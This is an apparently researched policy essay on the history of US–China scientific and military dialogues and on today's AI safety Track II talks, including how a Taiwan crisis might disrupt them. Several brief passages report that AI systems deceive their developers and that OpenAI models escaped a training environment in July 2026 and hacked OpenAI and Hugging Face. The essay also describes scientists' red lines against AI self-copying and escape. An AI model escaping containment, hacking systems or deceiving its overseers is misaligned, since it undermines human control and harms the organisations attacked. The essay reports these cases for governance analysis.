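On the night of 3 June 1989, Chinese troops fired on pro-democracy demonstrators in Beijing, killing hundreds, perhaps thousands. Frank Press, the president of the NAS, telexed his counterpart at the Chinese Academy of Sciences that all exchanges would stop "for the time being". The decision affected about 200 scholars and a dozen or so yearly meetings, according to Physics Today's *Far from Beijing, Chinese Students in US Fear for Future of Science*.

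When the NAS suspended its Soviet meetings in 1980, it exempted arms control. It apparently made no such exception when it suspended meetings with China. CISAC and Chinese experts had planned to meet in the United States in 1989 or 1990, and Wang thinks the suspension is the most likely reason they did not. War with China seemed remote in 1989, so the NAS probably saw less need for an exception.

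President George H. W. Bush had already halted military contacts, and on 20 June the White House (1989) suspended high-level official exchanges. Within two weeks, while the two countries' scientists were not talking, Bush secretly sent his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, to Beijing for high-level talks.

In August 1989 China reportedly wanted to postpone Fulbright exchanges for a year in retaliation for American sanctions and the shelter Americans had given to dissidents, according to the Chronicle of Higher Education's *China Is Reported About to Postpone All Fulbright Exchanges for a Year* (1989). The best-known dissident was Fang Lizhi, an astrophysicist who had taken refuge in the US embassy. Physics Today's *A Year After Tiananmen Square, Scientists Propose China Boycott* describes how more than 200 scientists, including five Nobel laureates, vowed in May 1990 to boycott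 normal scientific relations with China until Fang and his family could leave. China let them go the following month, though it also had diplomatic reasons to do so.

Andrews reports in *NAS's Beijing Office Reopens Its Doors* that the NAS prepared to reopen its Beijing office that autumn, after 14 months. CISAC's talks resumed only in October 1991, in Irvine, California. Zhu led the Chinese group, on his first visit to the United States since 1950. He had used part of the break to expand his arms control staff, which suggests that he expected the talks to continue. In 1992 Fudan University in Shanghai hosted the Union of Concerned Scientists' *International Summer Symposium on Science and World Affairs* for younger arms control researchers.

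Military contacts did not resume until November 1993, according to the Congressional Research Service report *U.S.-China Military Contacts*. The American scientists had returned two years earlier. But they had left because of what the Chinese government did to its own people, and a clash at sea might not give them the same reason to leave.

Panofsky believed that the resumed talks probably helped persuade China to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. One obstacle was China's wish to keep the right to use nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes. He Zuoxiu, a physicist who had defended such explosions in the talks, changed his mind, but he said his reason was concern about radioactive pollution and denied that Panofsky had persuaded him.

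Another reason Zhu's group followed arms control closely was that China's weapons designers expected a complete test ban and wanted to finish their work before it came. After Washington moved towards a ban in 1992, Zhu and others persuaded their government to speed up its nuclear tests. China did not announce a halt until 29 July 1996, hours after its last test. If conversations with CISAC helped Zhu judge how much time he had, the Chinese government did use the channel, but partly to improve its weapons.

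### The Taiwan Strait, Belgrade and the Cox Report

In June 1995 Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, visited Cornell University, where he had studied. China postponed a trip to Washington by its defence minister, Chi Haotian, and over the next nine months fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan. In March 1996 the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. Senior officials still met during the crisis, but the military commanders had no direct line. Admiral Joseph Prueher, the American commander in the Pacific, later told a Chinese naval officer, "I remember wishing I had your telephone number". Chi visited Washington in December 1996.

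The Strait crisis is the closest precedent for a new Taiwan crisis, and the scientists' contacts seem to have survived it. Wang names the aftermath of Tiananmen and the accusations of 1999–2000 as times when politics disrupted their discussions, but does not mention the Strait crisis. This omission is fairly weak evidence that contact continued without interruption. It does not show that anyone used the contacts to address the crisis, and no scientist is known to have carried a message about the missiles.

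On 7 May 1999 American aircraft on a NATO mission mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. China suspended military contacts and several official dialogues, but senior defence talks resumed the following January. Less than three weeks after the bombing, a congressional committee under Christopher Cox published a report accusing China of stealing American nuclear weapons designs. Federal agents were also investigating Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, though prosecutors never charged him with espionage.

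These accusations ended a programme in 1999 that CISAC had helped to start. CISAC had convened the first meeting between American and Chinese nuclear laboratory experts, and by the late 1990s the laboratories were working together on ways to guard and account for nuclear material. The Americans supplied sensors, computers and software for a joint demonstration.

The Cox Report did longer-lasting damage than the bombing. In 2017 the Chinese government was still refusing to agree to broader nuclear work until Washington apologised for the report and acknowledged that the earlier cooperation had been legal. Congress opposed sending a letter to that effect. The two countries did carry out some smaller projects, including the removal of enriched nuclear fuel from Ghana that year. CISAC's dialogue survived, and in 2008 the two sides published a joint glossary of nuclear security terms.

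### The EP-3 collision and the military maritime talks

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the EP-3 made an emergency landing on Hainan Island, where the Chinese military held its 24 crew members for 11 days. Prueher, by then the American ambassador in Beijing, now had telephone numbers to call, but neither the foreign ministry nor the military would answer or return his calls.

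This time Washington imposed the longer break. A Defense Department memo of 30 April outlined a plan to suspend all contacts with the Chinese military. The White House objected, so the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, instead limited contacts and approved them case by case. Senior defence talks resumed in late 2002.

The two countries already had an agreement meant for such incidents, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), which they had signed in January 1998. But it only committed them to meet and discuss safety, and it contained no rules for encounters and no procedure for communicating in a crisis. They held their first joint exercise under the agreement, a search and rescue drill, in 2006, after eight years of talks.

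The MMCA's later record is uneven. No meetings took place in 2007. After Chinese ships harassed American surveillance ships in 2009, the two sides agreed to a special session that July (Minnick, *China, U.S. to Discuss Recent Naval Confrontations*, 2009). At a meeting in Honolulu in October 2010, Chinese officers rejected the idea that a collision could be an accident, because they held American surveillance responsible for any risk. The two sides held no main MMCA meeting in 2011 but held one in 2012. The talks were more regular by the middle of the decade, with sessions in November 2015 (U.S. Pacific Air Forces, *U.S., China Conclude Bilateral Maritime Talks*, 2015) and May 2016 (Vaughn, *Pacific Fleet Holds Military Maritime Consultative Agreement Talks, Enhances Cooperation with PLA*, 2016).

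In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose the MMCA as a model for government talks on AI. They argue that dialogues last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some value in them. The MMCA has lasted, but China cancelled or refused meetings when relations were bad, and the agreement did not help get Prueher's calls answered. It is a better model for routine discussion between crises than for communication during one.

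The defence hotline has similar limits. The Chinese military agreed to it in 2007, and an American admiral first used it in May 2008 to arrange earthquake relief. The defence secretary, Robert Gates, did not use it during the confrontations at sea in March 2009.

### Arms sales and unofficial visitors

From 2007 to 2010, American arms sales to Taiwan repeatedly led China to suspend military contacts. In late 2007 China refused an MMCA meeting and turned American warships, including two minesweepers in distress, away from Hong Kong. The MMCA met again in February 2008. After another sale in October 2008, China cancelled or postponed several exchanges. Minnick writes that the senior defence talks resumed in June 2009 after an 18-month gap, but the October sale explains less than half of that gap, since most of it came before the sale. In January 2010 China said it would postpone some military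 exchanges, and that year it declined to host Gates. He visited Beijing in January 2011.

The Sanya Initiative, one of several unofficial channels in these years, began in 2008 and brought together retired American and Chinese generals and admirals. Its Chinese members were unusually well connected, but they also asked the Americans to help with China's objections to the Taiwan Relations Act, the 1979 law under which the United States sells arms to Taiwan. Bill Owens, the retired admiral who led the American group, later published an article opposing the law. Observers pointed out that he had business interests in China.

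The 2010 suspension affected this group too, and the organisers postponed its next round. Owens told reporters he was "grieved" by the suspensions. He still met a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission in Beijing that May, and the round took place in October. Owens was able to meet a top Chinese commander while Gates could not get an invitation, but there is no sign that the meeting shortened the suspension.

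A separate series of unofficial nuclear talks lasted longer. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Pentagon, spent about $5 million on it over 15 years, according to the Center for Global Security Research (CGSR). American think tanks organised each session with a Chinese partner. The agency stopped paying in 2019 because fewer Chinese were taking part and China still would not agree to official nuclear talks. The break came from frustration and money, as it had for SADS in 1975, rather than from any single crisis. CGSR reconvened about a dozen experts from each country online in September 2020.

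### Pelosi's visit and what followed

On 2 August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the House of Representatives, landed in Taiwan. China began large military exercises around the island, and on 5 August it announced eight countermeasures. The first two columns below follow *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2022).

| Subject | Ministry's word | When it resumed |
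|---|---|---|
| Talks between theatre commanders | Cancelled | September 2024 |
| Defence Policy Coordination Talks | Cancelled | January 2024 |
| MMCA meetings | Cancelled | April 2024 |
| Repatriation of illegal immigrants | Suspended | By June 2024, with a large charter flight |
| Legal assistance in criminal cases | Suspended | No clear date |
| Cooperation against transnational crime | Suspended | No clear date |
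| Counternarcotics cooperation | Suspended | Agreed November 2023; working group met January 2024 |
| Climate talks | Suspended | November 2022 |

All three military talks that China cancelled eventually resumed, but they took longer to do so than the suspended climate talks, which restarted after Presidents Biden and Xi met in Bali. The MMCA working group had last met in December 2021, according to The Washington Times (2024), so it went 28 months without a meeting, 20 of them after China's announcement.

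The list still allowed some military contact. Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, met his Chinese counterpart in Cambodia in November 2022. On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. According to Kimmel, a former American diplomat, Austin tried to reach the Chinese defence minister on the hotline, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. China's defence ministry said the shooting had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Austin did not speak to a Chinese defence minister by telephone or video until April 2024.

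In July 2024 China suspended talks on arms control and non-proliferation, which the two governments had resumed only in November 2023. Its foreign ministry blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US*, suspects other reasons, partly because both official and unofficial discussions between experts had gone badly. If so, the arms sales gave China a convenient occasion to leave talks it already found unrewarding. The talks had not resumed by the end of the year. The suspension was selective, however, and in November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

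Unofficial contacts continued through much of this period. In July 2023 Henry Kissinger met the Chinese defence minister, Li Shangfu, in Beijing, a few weeks after Li had declined to hold talks with Austin. A White House spokesman complained that a private citizen could see the minister when the American government could not. In March 2024 American and Chinese experts met in Shanghai for their first semi-official nuclear talks in five years. American participants said the Chinese had assured them that Beijing would not threaten to use nuclear weapons over Taiwan. The Brookings Institution's talks with Tsinghua University on military AI apparently continued too. The National Academies list CISAC's China dialogue as in progress, but their undated page does not show whether it met in 2022 or 2023.

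This is reasonable evidence that contact survived, and Kissinger's visit shows that some private Americans kept access to China's top leaders. No government is known to have changed its policy because of any of these conversations. The assurance given in Shanghai was worth reporting to Washington, but the people who gave it could not commit the Chinese leadership to it.

### Dialogue as a penalty

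American officials often complain that China cuts off dialogue as punishment when the United States most needs it. Michael Schiffer, a Pentagon official, said in 2011 that military contacts should be neither a reward nor a penalty. Each interruption below is measured from the decision to stop, or from the shock, to the next known contact of the same kind.

| Shock | What stopped | Who stopped it | Approximate length |
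|---|---|---|---|
| Tiananmen, June 1989 | NAS exchanges and Beijing office | NAS | 14 months |
| | CISAC's China dialogue | Apparently the NAS | 28 months |
| | Military contacts | United States | 53 months |
| Lee Teng-hui's visit, June 1995 | Defence minister's trip | China | 18 months |
| Belgrade bombing, May 1999 | Senior defence talks | China | 8 months |
| Cox Report, May 1999 | Nuclear laboratory programme | Ended amid American accusations of spying | Not restored by 2017 |
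| EP-3 collision, April 2001 | Senior defence talks | United States | 20 months |
| Arms sales, autumn 2007 | MMCA | China | 4 months |
| Arms sales, October 2008 | Senior defence talks | China | 8 months |
| Arms sales, January 2010 | Defence secretary's visit | China | 12 months |
| Pelosi's visit, August 2022 | Three sets of military talks | China | 17 to 25 months |
| Balloon, February 2023 | Calls between defence ministers | China | 14 months |
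| Arms sales, July 2024 | Arms control talks | China | Still suspended at the end of 2024 |

China made most of these decisions, including all those that followed events involving Taiwan. But the United States imposed the longest measured break, after Tiananmen, and another long one after the EP-3 collision. In February 2023 the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, postponed a trip to Beijing because of the balloon. The Congressional Research Service describes military contacts as a point of leverage for American leaders. The complaint therefore fairly describes Chinese practice, but Washington has done the same thing.

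Chinese officials and researchers describe their practice differently. The foreign ministry called the measures of August 2022 justified and not excessive (Wang, 2022, *China cancels range of US exchanges after slapping sanctions on Pelosi*). It saw them as a response to a provocation, because Washington had ignored repeated warnings about Pelosi's visit. Chen Zhou, a researcher at the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science, offered a more general explanation in 2011, saying that Western militaries expect openness to produce trust, while China's military needs trust before it can be open. He wanted the two countries to develop common interests and respect each other's strategic interests first. By this reasoning, an arms sale to Taiwan removes the basis for talks, and continuing them would suggest that China could accept the sale.

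A 1999 study by the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, found the same difference. The Americans started with practical contacts between officers and hoped these would lead to agreement on larger questions, while the Chinese wanted that agreement first.

There is also a military argument for withholding contact. American officers want safety rules and hotlines to prevent collisions during surveillance close to China's coast, whereas the Chinese military wants the surveillance to stop. Making it safer could also make it easier to continue. Kurt Campbell, a former American official who worked on Asia under two presidents, wrote in 2014 that China deters opponents by keeping them uncertain, so closer contact between the two militaries could weaken its deterrent. If he was right, China may be leaving hotline calls unanswered deliberately, and a better hotline will not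 help. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) cites the poor performance of earlier crisis lines as a reason to doubt the value of an AI incidents hotline.

This argument has limits. In 2010 China's defence minister, Liang Guanglie, acknowledged the danger of accidents and compared them to a gun going off while someone is cleaning it. In 2014 China and the United States agreed on rules for encounters at sea and on notice of major military activities. China also does not impose penalties automatically. In December 2015 the Obama administration announced about $1.8 billion in arms sales to Taiwan, and the MMCA talks still went ahead the following May.

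## The AI safety dialogues with China as they stand

Chinese and Western AI scientists held their first International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023, eight months after the balloon incident. They have met four times since, most recently in London in April 2026. The series began after the breaks of 2022 and early 2023 and has not faced a crisis on that scale.

The scientists' dialogue did continue through a quieter break in official talks. American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024 and did not formally do so again until September 2026. In between, the scientists met in Venice, Shanghai and London. Other unofficial groups kept talking too, including one run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University since 2019.

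### The five IDAIS meetings

Four scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. All four also signed the latest statement, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The details of the earlier meetings come from IDAIS itself.

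| Meeting | Leading signatories | Main recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Bengio, Yao, Russell, Zhang | Coordinated global action on AI safety research and governance |
| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Yao, Russell, Zhang, Fu Ying | "Red lines" that no AI developer should cross |
| Venice, 5–8 September 2024 | Bengio, Yao, Hinton, Russell, Mary Robinson | Treat AI safety as a global public good and prepare jointly for emergencies |
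| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | Hinton, Yao, Bengio, Russell, Zhang, Fu Ying | Mandatory safety checks, and red lines that outsiders can verify |
| London, 17–19 April 2026 | Bengio, Yao, Russell, Zhang | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological attacks |

The statements are not binding. In Beijing, the signatories said that scientists and governments working together had "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe" during the Cold War. The history of Pugwash and SADS is better evidence that governments helped than that scientists did.

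The Beijing red lines mostly concerned AI systems that escape human control, for instance by copying or improving themselves without permission. In Venice the scientists proposed a way to enforce the red lines, which appears in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Developers would have to show their own country's authorities that a system would not cross the red lines, and governments could bar companies that did not comply from their markets. The Shanghai meeting dealt with evidence that some systems already deceive their developers.

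The signatories in London worried mainly about criminals and terrorists. They expected people with very few resources to gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, according to Tsinghua University's text of the statement (2026). They wanted governments and developers to agree on a level of hacking ability above which developers must test a model before release, and to write this into law. They also asked the leading AI countries, naming the United States and China, to share signs of AI-enabled attacks. American and Chinese officials can probably agree to oppose terrorists more easily than to restrain their own companies, although the London proposals would require some of both.

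### Who runs IDAIS and whom it reaches

The Safe AI Forum, a small non-profit, runs the series. It began in 2023 as a project of FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, and became independent in 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). It usually has a local partner, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory in 2025 or Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative in 2026.

The known funding comes from Western philanthropy. The Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn gave $500,000 in 2024, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee*. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists grants of $300,000 for 2025 and $150,000 for 2026. These are modest sums from very few donors. SADS, which depended on a Ford Foundation grant, had to close when the grant expired in 1975.

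IDAIS has better access in Beijing than in Washington. After both meetings in China, the scientists presented their statement to senior Chinese officials. The organisers say the officials "expressed enthusiasm" in 2024. In Venice, the scientists presented their statement to a group of policymakers and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. IDAIS reports no similar meeting with American officials, and it has never met in the United States.

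Some Chinese signatories also have close ties to the state. Fu Ying is a former vice foreign minister, and Wei Kai, who signed in Shanghai, works at a research institute under the industry ministry. Nobody has published a record of any Chinese decision comparable to the Soviet party's 1980 vote on the CISAC talks, so it is unclear who in Beijing approves IDAIS. But IDAIS has met twice in China, once with a state-backed laboratory as host, so officials must at least tolerate it.

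Few of the signatories work for companies that build the most advanced models. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai. On the Chinese side, the head of Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance signed in Beijing, Zhipu's chief scientist signed in Venice, and a co-founder of StepFun signed in Shanghai. The lists for the first four meetings include nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba.

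Companies have reason to be wary of these dialogues. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, point out that some safety methods also make a model more useful. For example, training a model on human ratings of its answers helps its developer control it, but would help a rival's military just as much. Even discussing research priorities can reveal a company's capabilities. Guest and Williams suggest safer subjects, such as lessons from outside audits.

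IDAIS's shortage of company staff would matter in an emergency. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which companies, universities and specialist groups understand the most advanced systems, while governments have the power to act. IDAIS has many university experts but few people who could tell an official what a company's unreleased model had just done.

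### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Brookings, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have been discussing AI and national security since 2019. Two American participants who had worked in the White House, Ryan Hass and David Edelman, described the talks in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast they recorded at a United Nations conference that summer. Edelman had just appeared on stage with Xiao, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director.

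Edelman said the dialogue rested on "mutual interest", not mutual trust. Both governments fear that terrorists or criminals will use AI for hacking or for making biological weapons, and neither wants an accidental war. He thought outside experts could look for possible overlap between the two countries' policies, because governments could deny any connection with the results and serving officials had no time for "100-hour dialogues". But he did not think a Track II group could ever claim better access than official talks.

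Hass called progress "jagged". Some meetings seemed to achieve nothing, and then the talks would suddenly become much more productive.

A dialogue that never depended on trust is less vulnerable when relations worsen, but a shared interest does not guarantee that the two sides will keep talking. The American and Chinese militaries both had an interest in preventing collisions at sea, but China still cancelled their safety talks in 2022.

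It is unclear whether the Brookings–Tsinghua talks paused after Pelosi's visit that August and the balloon incident the following February. Hass and Edelman spoke of seven years of dialogue and mentioned no pause, but they did not say that the group met in those months. China required arriving travellers to quarantine until January 2023, so any session in late 2022 was probably online, whatever the state of relations. By May 2024, the Tsinghua centre had published an interim report on the dialogue, which Guest and Williams cite. The talks evidently survived, though there may have been a gap of several months.

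### Thailand, Beijing and Singapore

Around the time of the official Geneva talks in May 2024, a group of American and Chinese experts met in Thailand. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* does not name the hosts or funders, but it describes the discussions in unusual detail. The Americans included Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and a former senior official who spoke anonymously.

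The Americans found early on that their Chinese colleagues preferred to discuss broad principles, so they set up exercises. In one, an AI-controlled weapon shoots down another country's aircraft and kills the pilot. The side that owns the weapon says its algorithm made a mistake. The participants soon realised that nobody would believe this unless the two countries had already shown each other how they tested such weapons. They then worked on definitions, a voluntary code of conduct, and standards for testing weapons and investigating accidents.

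The talks were sometimes uncomfortable. During a discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese official suggested, perhaps jokingly, that a 75 per cent safety level would be enough and that a failure would mean one dead American.

The Americans in this group met Pentagon officials before the Thailand session and planned to meet them again afterwards. The anonymous participant assumed that someone at each meeting was collecting information for Chinese intelligence, and did not mind, because a report sent that way would reach Beijing faster. CISAC's Soviet partners had worked under party instructions in much the same way.

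The Asia Society, an American organisation, holds a broader Track 1.5 dialogue with the International Department of the Chinese Communist Party. About 40 people attended the third round in Beijing on 25 August 2026, according to *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (Feng, 2026). The Chinese side included government officials as well as scholars, while the Americans came from business and policy circles. The agenda included trade as well as AI. The day before the dialogue, the visitors met Wang Huning, one of the party's most senior leaders.

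Because a party department was co-host, the Americans could be sure that the Chinese leadership would hear what they said. Feng names no serving American official, so it is less clear who in Washington would hear about it. The previous round was in June 2024, so the two sides had gone 26 months without a meeting.

Singapore provides a third place to meet. It hosted the first International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety in May 2025, according to *International Scientific Exchange 2026* (2026), a page from IMDA, the Singapore government's digital agency. The second took place on 18 and 19 May 2026. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists a steering committee that includes Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang, the four founders of IDAIS. Leading American AI companies are represented on the committee only through Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an association they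 set up to work on safety.

In September 2026, Bloomberg Opinion columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote that Chinese and Western groups had held "a dozen such discussions" since 2023. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) gives no source for the number, but it draws on Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that has also surveyed these dialogues, so the count may have come from there. IDAIS, the Asia Society, Singapore and Thailand account for eleven meetings, not counting any by Brookings and Tsinghua, so Thorbecke is probably counting separate series, each of which may have met several times.

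A dozen series could still depend on a fairly small circle of people. Yao, Zhang and Xiao all work at Tsinghua, as does Xue Lan, who signed three IDAIS statements and helps steer the Singapore exchange. Even with this many series, opportunities for direct contact had become "increasingly limited" by September 2026, according to Xiao. She wrote that researchers needed to be able to attend without worrying about trouble with future travel, and she recommended meeting online or in third countries. Three of the five IDAIS meetings were in Britain or Italy.

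### The official dialogue since Geneva

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments would talk about AI, but officials met only once, in Geneva the following May. Hass calls that meeting "shambolic". The two sides had not prepared together and arrived with different ideas of what they were there to discuss.

AI came up again when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 and agreed with Xi to establish an intergovernmental dialogue. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue would aim to keep powerful models out of the hands of "non-state actors" and could start within four to eight weeks, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. It started after eighteen weeks, on 20 September, when Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade talks in New York, as reported in China Daily's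 *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

China's commerce ministry described this as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Ten days earlier, Thorbecke had argued that safety talks should be kept separate from the economic contest, so that neither side could trade them for tariffs or chips. The arrangement gave the dialogue powerful sponsors and a regular schedule, but it also meant that a trade dispute could hold up safety discussions.

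During Xi's visit to Washington later that week, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They issued separate statements, which may be why *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. The American statement refers to "Super Intelligence", or SI, but this is Trump's preferred name for AI and does not limit the talks to systems smarter than people (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

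A breach that July had shown how an incident channel might be useful. A group of OpenAI's models broke out of their training environment and hacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026). Xiao adds that an open-source Chinese model helped to contain the attack. If models escaped into a Chinese power company in a similar way, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether this was an accident or an American attack.

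The channel was still a plan on 10 November, when Bessent described it in a speech in New York, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, the governments had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They had promised another round of the dialogue in November, but it is unclear whether it took place.

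Bessent had also said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before their release and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen that month.

The official dialogue matters to the unofficial ones because it shows Chinese participants that the subject is safe to discuss. Kyle Chan of Brookings described it as a "green light from the top" in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). If Beijing suspended the official talks, cautious Chinese scientists might stay away from the unofficial ones too, although they kept attending IDAIS during the freeze that began in 2024.

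### Whether governments have used the scientists' ideas

The most important agreement so far is the one Biden and Xi reached in November 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons. Experts in the unofficial talks had been discussing AI and nuclear command for some time, and Shanahan cited the subject as one of his reasons for taking part. The idea may have passed from them to the two presidents, but the earlier discussions don't prove that it did.

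There is little evidence that Track II talks led to the statement. The Pentagon had already published the same principle as American policy in October 2022, so Washington did not need Track II to suggest it. China's agreement is harder to explain. Private conversations may have reassured Chinese officials that the proposal was not a trap, but no participant is known to have produced a memo or draft that shows this. China also gave up very little, since the statement required no inspections and set no limits on weapons.

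*China-US launch AI dialogue* credits the official talks in Geneva. That is also possible, although the meeting Hass describes seems unlikely to have produced a breakthrough. Almost the only evidence for either explanation is the order of events.

The anonymous participant in the Thailand talks went further, claiming that AI would probably not have been on the agenda when Biden and Xi met in November 2023 if Track II experts had not prepared the ground. By this account, officials had to feel comfortable with a complicated subject before they could recommend it to their leaders, and former officials helped by describing the talks to old colleagues "over a beer". This is a believable account of how access works, but it comes from someone with a stake in the talks, as Rotblat's stories about Pugwash did. There were also other reasons to discuss AI that autumn. ChatGPT had been in the news for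 a year, and two weeks before the summit China had attended an international meeting on AI safety in Britain.

A similar official position followed the London statement of April 2026 more quickly. The signatories asked the United States and China to work together against dangerous uses of AI by non-state actors, and less than a month later Bessent gave almost the same aim for the official dialogue. But he could have reached that position without ever hearing of IDAIS, because he and the signatories were probably reacting to the same news. That spring Anthropic's Mythos model had shown how good AI was becoming at hacking, and a Chinese think tank with close ties to the state cited it in an essay published as Trump arrived in Beijing.

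The same essay offers firmer evidence of influence, though the influence is indirect. Its account of how quickly AI was advancing relied on the International AI Safety Report, a research review chaired by Bengio. The Carnegie Endowment describes the report as the largest international collaboration on AI safety so far (Singer and Munga, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Scientists' findings are therefore reaching people who advise the Chinese government, but in this case they did so through a public document, which required no private meeting.

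Xi himself may have absorbed some of these concerns. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, he mentioned the danger of losing control of AI, apparently for the first time, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. IDAIS scientists had taken this warning to senior officials in Beijing in 2024 and in Shanghai in 2025. However, the DigiChina contributors doubt that Xi meant the same thing as the scientists. An essay in the party's main theoretical journal, published the day before the speech, used "human control" more broadly, to include preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI. The scientists in Shanghai were worried more narrowly about a system that deceives its makers and resists being corrected.

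## What a Taiwan crisis would do to the AI dialogues

The AI dialogues have never been through a Taiwan crisis, so any forecast has to rest on what they need and which of those things a crisis would take away. Current laws and the record of earlier breaks provide some evidence, but most of the conclusions are inferences.

A dialogue between Chinese and Western AI scientists needs six things:

- approval from the Chinese universities, laboratories and official bodies that host meetings or send people to them
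- a venue that both sides can reach
- legal permission for both sides to talk
- money
- a private way to exchange messages between meetings
- an official on each side who is willing to listen

The first five keep people in contact, and the sixth gives them access. A dialogue needs all six at once, so it is more fragile than any one of them. If each has an 80 per cent chance of surviving a crisis, and each fails independently, the chance that all six survive is only 26 per cent (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). In practice they would often fail together, which would raise that chance, though never above 80 per cent.

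### Three levels of crisis

The mildest crisis is a political shock, such as a visit or an arms sale, which China answers by suspending talks, as it did in August 2022. The next is a quarantine or blockade lasting months. In a quarantine, Chinese coast guard ships would stop and inspect some vessels heading for Taiwan, while in a blockade the navy would try to cut the island off. The most serious is fighting between American and Chinese forces. The table gives a rough guess at what would happen to each need.

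| Need | Political shock | Quarantine or blockade | Fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese approval | Slower | Doubtful | Very unlikely |
| Venue | Third countries | Third countries, for those allowed to leave China | Almost none |
| Legal permission | Little change | New sanctions likely | Special licences needed |
| Money | Little change | Payments to China delayed | Payments to China blocked |
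| Private messages | Still possible | Risky for the Chinese side | Risky for both sides |
| Official who will listen | Fewer in Beijing | Few, but perhaps keener | Very few |

### What the law already restricts

Chinese AI experts had less freedom to travel and talk by late 2026 than when IDAIS began in 2023. Rules that took effect on 15 September 2026 let the authorities stop people from leaving China on suspicion of breaking the rules on exports or trade in technology and so putting the country's industry or technology at risk, according to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026). The News International's *China tightens exit restrictions for citizens to safeguard national technology security* (2026) adds that the authorities can also impose travel bans for misconduct abroad. A scientist who says too much at one meeting might therefore be unable to attend the next.

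Monitor's *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino* (2026), a Slovenian report, says that leading Chinese AI experts must get approval from the central authorities even for a short private trip abroad. The rules cover start-up founders as well as managers and senior researchers at companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, and now also their spouses and children. It is unclear how far the restrictions apply to university professors, who make up most of the Chinese side of IDAIS.

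Older laws also discourage frank conversation. China's Counter-Espionage Law, widened in 2023, covers documents and data that bear on national security, even if they are unclassified. The secrecy law requires people who handle state secrets to get approval before going abroad.

On 16 October 2026 China published draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI (Global Times, *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026). According to a Chinese magazine article (荣, *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, 2026), the draft restricts a large model's core technology if the model took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten. The draft mainly affects companies that sell or license their technology to foreigners, or install an unpublished model abroad. It exempts technology that is already public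 through open-source release or academic papers.

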